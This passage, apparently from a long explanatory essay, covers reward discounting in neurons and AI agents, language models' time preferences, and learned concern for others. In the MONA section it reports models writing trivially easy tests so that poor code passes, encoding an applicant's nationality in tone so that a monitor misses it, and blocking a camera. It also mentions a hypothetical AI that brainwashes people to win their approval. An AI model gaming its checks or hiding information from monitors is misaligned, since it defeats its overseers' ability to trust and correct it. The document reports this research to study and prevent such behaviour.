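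The researchers fitted a discount factor to each of 50 neurons and found an average of 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away keeps about 38% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation above the average, and about 2% for a neuron one standard deviation below. They also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor toward a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (0.45), which suggests that how steeply a neuron discounts future reward is partly a property of the neuron itself.

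Exponential discounting fitted the individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting. An earlier study had found the opposite, perhaps because it included responses to unannounced rewards, and those responses tend to be unusually large. But a mixture of exponential discounters can still produce hyperbolic choices. Suppose a brain averages two value estimates, one with γ = 0.2 per day and the other with γ = 0.95. A reward of 15 tomorrow is then worth (3 + 14.25)/2, or about 8.6, so the brain prefers 10 now. If both rewards are ten days further off, the short-sighted estimate is close to zero for both, and the far-sighted one determines the choice. The smaller reward is now worth 3.0 and the larger one 4.3, so the brain prefers the larger one, even though neither estimate has changed its own ranking. An even mixture of every discount factor from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + D), the formula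 in the table. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had built a model on this principle, with many small agents that each had their own γ.

Estimating value over several horizons also preserves information that a single horizon loses. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 after one step and a reward of 10 after two steps are both worth 8.1. A second estimate with γ = 0.5 distinguishes them, at 4.5 and 2.5. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that mouse dopamine neurons differ in how they discount delay and respond to reward size. The researchers could use 450 milliseconds of the neurons' activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of the coming reward's possible sizes and arrival times. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible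 Futures* (2025), the neurons became more sensitive to distant rewards when rewards were usually delayed, though the optimistic neurons remained more optimistic than the others.

It is less clear that these neurons determine how patient an animal is. The mice in Masset and colleagues' odor task didn't choose between a sooner and a later reward. Their licking before the water came, which the researchers used as a behavioral measure of discounting, did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors. Sousa and colleagues found that the reward times they decoded from the neurons correlated with the mice's anticipatory behavior. That links the neurons to when a mouse expects a reward, but a mouse can know when a reward is due and still be unwilling to wait for it.

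### Addiction, patience and cooperation

People with addictions tend to discount the future more steeply than others when they choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Steep discounters may be more likely to start taking drugs, or drug use may make people discount more steeply. Poverty could contribute to both, since someone who can't pay this week's rent has good reason to take the money now. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's discounting before they first use a drug, or give drugs to randomly chosen animals. In theory, compulsive drug-taking doesn't require steep discounting, because Redish's model produces compulsive use by inflating the drug's value while the discount factor stays the same.

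If drugs do shorten the horizon, they might do it by changing which part of the striatum controls behavior. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect long horizons in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and short ones in the dorsolateral striatum. Keiflin and Janak had described dopamine responses to cocaine cues moving from the nucleus accumbens to the dorsolateral striatum after prolonged use. An animal that relied more on the dorsolateral striatum might therefore choose more short-sightedly, but this is only a conjecture.

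The theoretical link between patience and cooperation is clearer. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. The partner cooperates until it is cheated, then never cooperates again. With discount factor γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), and cheating from the start is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two are equal at γ = 0.5. Cheating is worth more below that (5.7 against 5 at γ = 0.4), and cooperating is worth more above it (30 against 14 at γ = 0.9).

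Neither agent has to care about the other for this to work. Two firms can use the same reasoning to keep prices high at their customers' expense, so patience can support harmful arrangements as well as good ones.

Experimenters can test the theory by varying the chance that a game continues after each round, which serves as the discount factor γ. People generally cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. This is causal evidence that how much the future matters affects cooperation, but it doesn't show that patient people are more cooperative. If patience and cooperativeness do go together, the reason might be trust, because someone who expects others to keep their word has more reason both to wait and to cooperate.

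### What sets an AI agent's horizon

People who call an AI agent short-sighted could be referring to its discount factor, the length of its training episodes (complete runs of a task), when a grader scores its work, or the preference it shows when choosing between sooner and later results.

Suppose a coding agent can take a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 now but corrupts a customer's database at step 50, a harm of 100. How much that harm counts in training depends on the first three settings:

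| Discount factor | Episode length | When the grader scores the result | Weight of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 steps | At every step | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 steps | At every step | 100 |
| 1 | 40 steps | At every step | 0 |
| 1 | 40 steps | At step 60, after checking the database | 100 |

The agent in the third row doesn't discount at all, but it learns from the return r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₀, and the harm arrives ten steps after the last term. Raising γ can't fix this. The designer has to lengthen the episode, delay the grading, or have someone predict the harm and subtract it from the reward. Some programs add an estimate of future value when a time limit cuts off a task, but that helps only if the estimate already reflects the harm.

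Language model training often uses one reward per answer and no discount factor. The horizon then depends on what the grader checks and when. For example, a unit test that runs as soon as the code is finished can't penalize a fault that appears a month later.

A model trained this way may still take later harm into account, since it may have learned from human writing that corrupting a database is bad. But each time it takes the shortcut, training makes the shortcut more likely, and the later harm produces no penalty to offset this.

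### Time preference in language models

A model's choices between sooner and later rewards are the easiest of the four to measure from outside. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the trials, and calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

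The discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 11.3%, discounted future rewards much more steeply than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 5.4%. The models' choices were mostly consistent, and adding a user's name to the prompt had little effect.

A gap of this size could matter a great deal if it applied to harm. A harm of size 100 that occurs in fifty years would count as about 15 at a rate of 3.8% but less than 0.5 at 11.4%, so an immediate gain of 1 would outweigh it only at the higher rate. But a model might use an interest rate for a user's money and not apply it to injuries. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates apply in other contexts.

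*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the hyperbolic formula A/(1 + kD) for the present value of a reward A after a delay D. A larger k means steeper discounting. The paper puts k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If D is in days, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now at the human k and at least $67 at the models' k.

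The same researchers found that a patient answer may involve little reasoning about time. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. In about half of those cases, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most tested models' choices did not fit standard discounting. Consistent time preferences seem to be more common in larger, more capable models.

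These preferences are also fairly easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-4B's activations, and the odds that the model favored a long-term option over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

These preferences more plausibly come from imitating human writing than from a discount factor, which the training often lacks. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model attributed its choice to "a model of common human decision-making" and mentioned research on hyperbolic discounting. This is weak evidence, because models' explanations of their own answers can be wrong.

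A model's answers to money questions may also be a poor guide to its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers on standard preference tests with their play in games about shared money and resources. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict play, although a description fitted to one game helped predict the others. The tests covered concern for oneself, others, equality and the environment, but not patience. Answers about $100 could still have the same weakness.

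Abels and colleagues' method also separates discounting from failure to plan. In one of their games, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. A model might take too much because it predicts the collapse but gives it little weight, because it considers only the current round, or because it plans well but gives no weight to what happens to the other player. The researchers estimate these possibilities together because any of them can produce the same greedy move.

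### The case for a short horizon

A short horizon can also be an advantage when the reward is wrong, because a far-sighted agent has more ways to exploit the error. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses short horizons to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through a plan whose steps produce that reward only in combination.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Training rewards each action only for its immediate result, as if γ were 0. To make the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a score for how helpful the action seems likely to be later. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total:

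immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turned out. In the example at the start of this section, an overseer who foresees the harm can subtract 100 from the immediate reward, and the agent refuses even with γ = 0. If the overseer doesn't foresee the harm, the agent acts.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing those tests with it. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, because its training didn't reward it for making its own later work easier.

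In the second task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English applicant with identical finances, whom it was supposed to reject, as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged these rewrites. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's accuracy barely changed.

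The third task was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one of the two blocks so that it could push both into the hole. An agent with a horizon of one step did not, because obstructing the camera earned no reward by itself.

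In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same model and rewards, and differed only in whether a later reward could strengthen an earlier action. This makes the experiments unusually good evidence that the horizon itself affects behavior, although each of these tasks had only two steps.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, a model could still write a program that lists the expected answers. Africa and Ting's models would have the same incentive to inflate their own grades under MONA, since the grade is rewarded immediately. An agent can also try to mislead the overseer, and a model that developed a preference for long-term schemes elsewhere in training might still pursue them.

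Preventing reward hacking depended on the overseer not knowing the outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the reward hacking returned.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize it as good. The 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would be unlikely to find such a move. They consider the method unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025 and intend it for later ones whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

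Designers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes. In the grid game, when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to push a block into the hole but too short for it to learn to obstruct the camera.

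## Learning to value other people's welfare

An agent that learns from prediction errors will care about other people only if their welfare affects its reward or its learned values. Suppose a girl gets a reward of 1 from each hug. Seeing her brother get a hug is a similar experience, so at first she gives it a value of 0.8. But seeing it brings her no reward, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 0.4 after one of his hugs, 0.2 after two and 0.1 after three. If his happiness itself gave her a reward of 0.3, the value would settle at 0.3 instead.

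The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. On this view, a brain represents "I am happy" and "my friend is happy" in similar ways, so the value it has learned for the first spills over to the second. Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would quickly remove the spillover. He gives the example of tofu and feta, which look alike, though adults who have tasted both can love one and hate the other. Byrnes concludes that lasting concern for others needs its own mechanism.

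A reader objected that such concern might last if other people's well-being often predicts one's own, as it does for a child who depends on its parents. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood lessons once their situation changes. For instance, children learn that they must not drive, then drive without hesitation once they are old enough.

### How other people's outcomes become rewarding

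In *vicarious reward*, someone else's gain is itself rewarding. Brain scans suggest this has limits. In *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, adolescents won money for themselves, for a charity, or for both. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose when both gained, but not when the charity gained at the adolescent's expense.

Another person's happiness can also acquire value by predicting one's own rewards. Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes experiments by the psychologists Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel. Participants watched a cartoon character go through good and bad moments, and gained or lost points after each scene. Those who had consistently gained points from the character's good moments later reported more empathy for the character, even when no points were at stake. They were also more likely to choose gifts the character liked when doing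 so meant losing points. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view that such feelings vanish once the reward stops, although a feeling for a cartoon character might not last for years.

People can also learn empathy by watching others. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants saw other people react with high or low empathy to someone's pain, and their own empathy changed as a result. A model based on prediction errors about those reactions closely matched the change.

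Approval and punishment can make an agent that is indifferent to others' welfare treat them well, but only to the extent that people notice what it does. Suppose a theft brings a reward of 2 and getting caught brings a penalty of 10. Stealing then yields −1 on average if 30% of thieves are caught, but +1 if only 10% are. Punishment can still leave a person averse to stealing itself, as Cushman proposed for hitting and pushing.

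Any of these sources of reward can support planned, habitual or reflexive helping. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) uses these three kinds of control to explain why generosity is sometimes deliberate and sometimes immediate.

### Prediction errors on a stranger's behalf

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, scanned participants' brains while they learned which symbols tended to win rewards. The rewards went to the participant in some rounds, to another person in others, and to nobody in the rest. When the reward went to another person, the prediction error was the difference between what that person got and what the participant had expected them to get.

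Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe, tracked these errors when participants were learning for the other person, but not when learning for themselves or for nobody. More empathic people learned faster for the other person, and their response in this region was more specific to that kind of learning.

Studying patients with brain damage can test whether learning depends on the region, which a brain scan can't. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 28 patients with damage to the surrounding ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. One symbol in each pair won points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Compared with both other groups, the patients with ventromedial damage were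 less accurate when learning for another person than when learning for nobody. They learned unusually little from the other person's wins and unusually much from the other person's failures to win. This is a poor way to learn the task because the better symbol fails a quarter of the time, and one unlucky result can drive the learner away from it. Damage to the subgenual region and to a neighboring part of the cingulate was especially disruptive.

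These experiments measure how well people learn what helps someone better than they measure how much people care. Participants gave up nothing to win points for the stranger, and a person can learn what pleases someone without caring about them, as a con artist does. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses a monkey study by Basile and colleagues that separates learning how to help from willingness to help. After surgery to remove the anterior cingulate cortex, monkeys could not learn which new actions helped another monkey, but they kept performing the helpful actions they had already learned.

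### Money for shocks

A better test of concern is what people will give up to spare someone pain. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) measured this in two studies of healthy volunteers, who each took a single dose of a drug or a placebo. The drug in one study, with 89 people, was 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. In the other, with 86 people, it was 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine.

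The researchers first adjusted an electric shock so that each person found it mildly painful but tolerable. Each participant then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The participant always received the money, but the shocks went to the participant in half the trials and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one trial and the researchers carried out that choice.

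People had to press a key to choose more shocks in half the trials and to choose fewer in the other half. A drug that only made people quicker to act would have increased harm in the first kind of trial and reduced it in the second.

Crockett and colleagues summarized each person's choices with a harm-aversion parameter, κ (kappa). Leaving out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the value of switching to the other option was:

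ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. A person with κ = 0 accepts any number of shocks for any extra money. A person with κ = 0.25 needs at least a third of a unit of money for each extra shock, and a person with κ = 0.5 needs at least a whole unit. Each person had one κ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's.

People on placebo were "hyperaltruistic", meaning they would pay about 10p more to prevent a shock to the stranger than to prevent one to themselves. Citalopram made people more averse to both. They would pay 60p to prevent a shock to themselves, compared with 35p on placebo, and 73p to prevent one to the stranger, compared with 44p. Over the whole task, they chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than people on placebo.

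Levodopa had a weaker and narrower effect. It did not significantly change either κ, but it reduced the gap between them, so people no longer reliably put the stranger's pain above their own. People on levodopa chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo. Neither drug changed pain thresholds, and differences in key-pressing speed did not explain the results.

The evidence about levodopa is fragile. Its effect on the gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040), and a direct test of whether the two drugs affected the gap differently was not significant (p = 0.152). Levodopa also did not make people callous, since they still gave a stranger's pain about the same weight as their own, as many moral theories require.

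Crockett and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be cautious about shocking strangers because they don't know how much the shock will hurt, and dopamine may reduce that uncertainty. Alternatively, learning that a shock will go to someone else may come as a relief. Levodopa might enlarge the resulting prediction error and make people pursue the money more eagerly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

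### Why more dopamine does not mean less morality

Other experiments with dopamine drugs have found very different effects. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, Talbot, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 37 patients on and off their usual dopamine medication. The patients could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle hard for a larger one, which went either to them or to a stranger. They generally worked harder for themselves, but the medication increased their willingness to work for the stranger relative to their willingness to work for themselves. The review *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes three trials in which healthy people divided money between themselves and others.

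| Drug | Effect on dopamine | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levodopa, in healthy people | Increases it | Money for shocks | Less priority for the stranger's pain |
| Usual medication, in Parkinson's patients | Boosts it | Effort for rewards | More willingness to work for a stranger, relative to oneself |
| Pramipexole, in women | Activates its receptors | Sharing money | Less for loved ones, more for distant people |
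| Amisulpride | Blocks its receptors | Sharing money | Women gave loved ones less, men gave them more |
| Tolcapone | Increases it | Sharing money | More equal division, no change in the total shared |

These results partly conflict because the tasks measure different things. A person who comes to dislike inequality will share money more evenly but will also stop favoring the stranger in Crockett and colleagues' task. A drug's effect may also depend on how much dopamine a person already has. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* suggests that the effect on generosity may follow an inverted U, with both too little and too much dopamine activity reducing sharing. The review still describes the social results as hard to interpret.

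Drugs can also change what people believe about others. *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people* reports that haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, made people less likely to think that someone who had treated them unfairly meant to harm them. A person who suspects less malice might behave more kindly without caring more about other people's welfare.

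A pill also can't reproduce the brief dopamine signal of a prediction error. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, researchers measured dopamine in patients who accepted or rejected offers to split some money while awake during brain surgery. Rapid changes in dopamine followed changes in the value of the offers, much as prediction errors would, whether the offers came from a person or a computer. But overall dopamine was higher when the other player was human. A drug that raises dopamine for hours could affect both signals.

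More basically, the same learning rule can serve sharing or stealing, so a stronger signal could speed up learning either one.

### Putting a partner's payoff into the reward

The designer of an artificial agent can add other people's outcomes to its reward directly. Consider a single round of the game that linked patience to cooperation, known as a prisoner's dilemma. As before, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, and a lone cheat gets 5. The cheated partner gets 0. The designer sets the agent's reward to:

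agent's payoff + w × partner's payoff

At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to its partner, and at w = 1 it counts both payoffs equally.

| Weight (w) | Partner cooperates: reward for cooperating / cheating | Partner cheats: reward for cooperating / cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 / 5 | 4 / 1.8 |

Cooperating with a partner who cooperates is the better choice when 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w has to exceed two-thirds. If the partner cheats, w only has to exceed one-quarter. An agent with a weight between these figures will cooperate only with partners who cheat, because cooperating with them lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3.

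An agent that weights its partner's payoff at more than two-thirds of its own always cooperates, so a partner who always cheats can exploit it forever. Concern for others therefore doesn't guarantee sensible treatment of them. Adding payoffs also lets a large gain to one person outweigh a serious harm to another, which is a limit of any single reward number.

### A robot that imagines being the cat

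In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer knows the partner's payoffs. A household robot would have to guess what is good or bad for the people and animals around it. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had their agent guess from its own experience. After each step, a Q-learning agent imagines trading places with the other creature and uses its own Q-values to estimate how good that position would be. It then learns a second set of values from a weighted average:

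β × (own reward + discounted future value) + (1 − β) × discounted value of the other's position

The agent picks its actions using this second set. The parameter β (beta) sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 it is an ordinary Q-learner, and at β = 0 it considers only the other creature. This closely resembles the spillover Millidge described, but the designers have built it into the learning target, so further learning doesn't erase it.

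In one test, a robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it survived in a room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, one could harm the other, depending on their positions. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. Selfish robots had an advantage because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. A robot with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned to avoid harming it, but this solution works only if the designer foresees the harm.

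In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to its collector, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The robot and the human split them most equally at β = 0.5, while a robot with β = 0.25 took fewer than the human.

The method assumes that others find the same things rewarding as the robot does. This is reasonable for avoiding falls and collisions, but not for plugging into a wall socket, which is rewarding for the robot but not for a cat. The researchers also built in a way for the robot to identify the other creature and construct the swapped view, even when the cat was out of sight. *EMOTE* (2023) addresses the assumption of shared rewards by inferring the other agent's rewards from its behavior, then training the learner on a weighted sum of those rewards and its own.

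### Moral rewards for language models

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) recommend combining explicit moral principles with learning. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they can conflict or fail to cover a new situation. Learning from human feedback is more flexible, but it leaves the agent's values implicit. In their approach, developers write a moral principle into the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to satisfy it.

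The same researchers applied this to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). They trained models on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with rewards based either on consequences, as in utilitarian ethics, or on actions, as in deontological ethics. A consequence-based reward could be the two players' combined payoff. An action-based reward could be a penalty of 3 for cheating a partner who cooperated in the previous round. With the payoffs above, cheating such a partner would bring 2 if the partner cooperated again and −2 if the partner cheated, while cooperating would bring 3 or 0. The agent would do better to cooperate, but there would be no penalty for cheating a partner who had just cheated.

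Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other simple games. But choosing between two labeled moves in a game is very different from deciding whether to mislead a customer.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) used moral rewards to train a language model on purely numerical games that contained no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, and when the games' difficulty matched the model's ability. Two-player games that reward reciprocity did not produce the effect. One possible reason is that a model can do well against a single partner by learning to return favors, while a public goods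 game gives it practice in helping a whole group.

A model can also learn such preferences by imitation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated what a self-interested player and a morally motivated player would each choose in a prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. A model trained on the morally motivated player's choices could act as if it valued its partner's payoff without being rewarded for it.

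### An AI with human social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how to motivate a future AI that uses model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning, much as Byrnes thinks the brain does. The proposal starts from two drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that they are suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to believe that an admired person thinks well of you. People can also get this reward by imagining how they look to others, which Byrnes thinks is the root of pride. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives toward enemies, such as pleasure in their pain.

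Both rewards depend on what the agent believes. *Reward Function Design*, also by Byrnes, contrasts them with rewards that depend only on visible behavior, which penalize an agent for lying only if it gets caught. It also explains why sympathy might persist as an agent learns. Someone who sees a large spider stays tense after closing their eyes, because the belief that the spider is there produces a negative reward. If the belief that a friend is suffering works the same way, it produces a negative reward even when the friend is far away. To build this into an AI, developers might have to find the parts of its network that represent human feelings and connect them to its reward.

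Byrnes wants both drives because a powerful AI with sympathy alone might keep everyone permanently drugged to maximize their pleasure. Approval Reward is meant to add honesty, respect for people's wishes and pride in following norms. Byrnes discusses several ways this could fail:

- **The wrong circle of concern.** The AI might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
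- **Dependence on a balance of power.** People may be honest partly because they could get caught. A far more powerful AI might have no such worry, or might seek approval by brainwashing people into admiring it. Byrnes replies that people also take pride in honesty when nobody is watching, but thinks this kind of motive develops only under certain conditions.
- **Sympathy gradually winning.** An AI that respects social norms but wants to maximize pleasure might slowly shift the norms until they permit what it wants. Byrnes thinks some strength of sympathy would avoid both this and indifference, but does not know what it is.

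An AI rewarded with approval could also learn the wrong lesson, because people reward it for seeming honest, which may be easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes therefore hopes to start with an AI that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding, which might grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. The resulting AI would advise people on the dangers of advanced AI, even when they disliked the advice. Byrnes writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favorite.

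The proposal is untested, and people who have these drives can still be cruel. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether imitating people is necessary. It argues that an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours as long as the AI behaves safely whenever it has a chance to go rogue. An AI that refused to deceive anyone might pass that test without sympathy or pride, although the essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives allow.

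## Whether maximizing reward amounts to a moral theory

Some philosophers think that maximizing reward commits an agent to a moral theory, although most rewards count things like points or passed tests rather than other people's welfare. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learning agent is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, counting everyone. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately instead of following general rules, and hedonists define the good as pleasure and the absence of pain.

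Roff's argument has three premises:

1. The agent judges an act by the future good it will bring.
2. The good is a signal that has no moral content of its own. Reward does for the agent what pleasure and pain do for the hedonist.
3. The agent tries to get as much of this signal as possible.

If the argument works, old objections to utilitarianism should predict how AI agents fail. Jeremy Bentham thought that pushpin, a children's game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Roff compares this to reward hacking, since an agent has no reason to prefer the intended way of earning reward to an unintended one that earns as much. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. Roff sees wireheading as the same problem, because a pure hedonist would plug in.

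### Testing the premises

Reward does not have to depend on an act's consequences. Suppose an agent loses 100 for every lie it tells, whatever happens as a result. If it doesn't discount the future, it would still lie once now to avoid having to lie twice later, since −100 is better than −200. Many people who believe in a rule against lying would refuse. So Roff is partly right, because adding up rewards lets an agent trade one violation against another. Discounting can hide this trade-off. If γ = 0.9 and the two later lies are ten steps away, their discounted penalty is only about 70, so the agent refuses to lie now.

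The comparison with pleasure is weaker, because a high reward doesn't imply that the agent feels anything or that anyone is better off. Roff accepts that choosing a reward is a moral decision, but in that case much of an agent's ethics depends on that choice.

Roff also writes that a maximizing agent will inevitably seek more and more reward, but this is true only if more reward is available. A cleaning robot that gets a reward of 1 for a clean floor, and nothing for making it cleaner, has no reason to keep cleaning once the floor is clean. Roff suggests a similar remedy, a signal modeled on the virtue of moderation that indicates when the agent has had enough.

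The biggest gap in the argument concerns whose good the agent maximizes. Roff notes that "utilitarianism is not a doctrine of egoism", and that a reinforcement learning agent has no moral feelings and need not be social. Yet Roff's example of act utilitarianism is someone who jumps a queue because their own time seems worth more. A utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone else. Suppose five people are waiting and each needs 2 minutes at the counter, so a newcomer who jumps to the front saves 10 minutes. If the newcomer needs 4 minutes, the others lose 20 minutes in total, but if the newcomer needs 1 minute, they lose 5. A utilitarian who cared only about waiting time would jump the queue only in the second case, while an egoist would jump it in both.

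In *From computational ethics to morality*, a reward defined over all of humanity gives utilitarianism, while a reward defined over one individual gives *ethical egoism*, the view that people should pursue their own interests. An agent that maximizes its own reward seems closer to the egoist, but maximizing reward may not serve the agent's interests. For example, a bomb-disposal robot might earn the most reward by shielding bystanders and being blown up.

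*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) offers a third reading, that reinforcement learning fits virtue ethics better than utilitarianism because learning is central to becoming virtuous and utilitarianism has no account of it. The paper acknowledges that the hard part is specifying a reward for living well. If the same equations can represent a utilitarian, an egoist and a person of good character, using them doesn't commit an agent to any of the three.

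### The objective and what it produces

The moral psychologists Cushman and Crockett draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same framework. They use stored action values to explain why people refuse to do harm even when it would bring better results. Their conclusion is compatible with Roff's because Roff describes the objective of training, while they describe a mechanism that training can produce.

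Suppose a hospital robot loses 10 points of reward whenever a patient complains, and patients complain when it enters without knocking. Its objective is to minimize complaints, and after enough of them it gives a low value to entering without knocking. One night a patient collapses behind a closed door. The robot knocks and waits for an answer, although going in would do more good and nobody would complain. It behaves as if it followed a rule of courtesy, although an observer who knew only its objective would expect it to weigh the consequences of each action.

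Philosophers make a similar distinction between utilitarianism as a standard of right action and as a way of making decisions. Someone can believe that the best act is the one with the best results, yet decide what to do by following rules. Roff thinks this position is unstable because, when breaking a rule would clearly do more good, the person must either break it, and so act like an act utilitarian, or keep it for no good reason. This is a serious problem for a person who holds both beliefs, but the hospital robot holds neither. The standard is in the training program, and nothing forces the robot to reconcile its habits with that standard.

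An agent that follows fixed rules can also maximize reward. *From computational ethics to morality* uses a theorem about decision problems with a finite number of situations and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. In any such problem, at least one of the best policies is a fixed list of rules of the form "in situation s, do a". An agent that looked up its actions in this list would get as much reward as one that worked out the consequences each time, as long as the problem stayed the same. The paper concludes that an objective ethics exists, given a reward. But the theorem also applies to a reward for cruelty, so it can't show that anyone ought to follow the best policy. Roff makes the same point using David Hume's argument that facts about how things are do not imply how they ought to be.

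### Motives that grew out of reward

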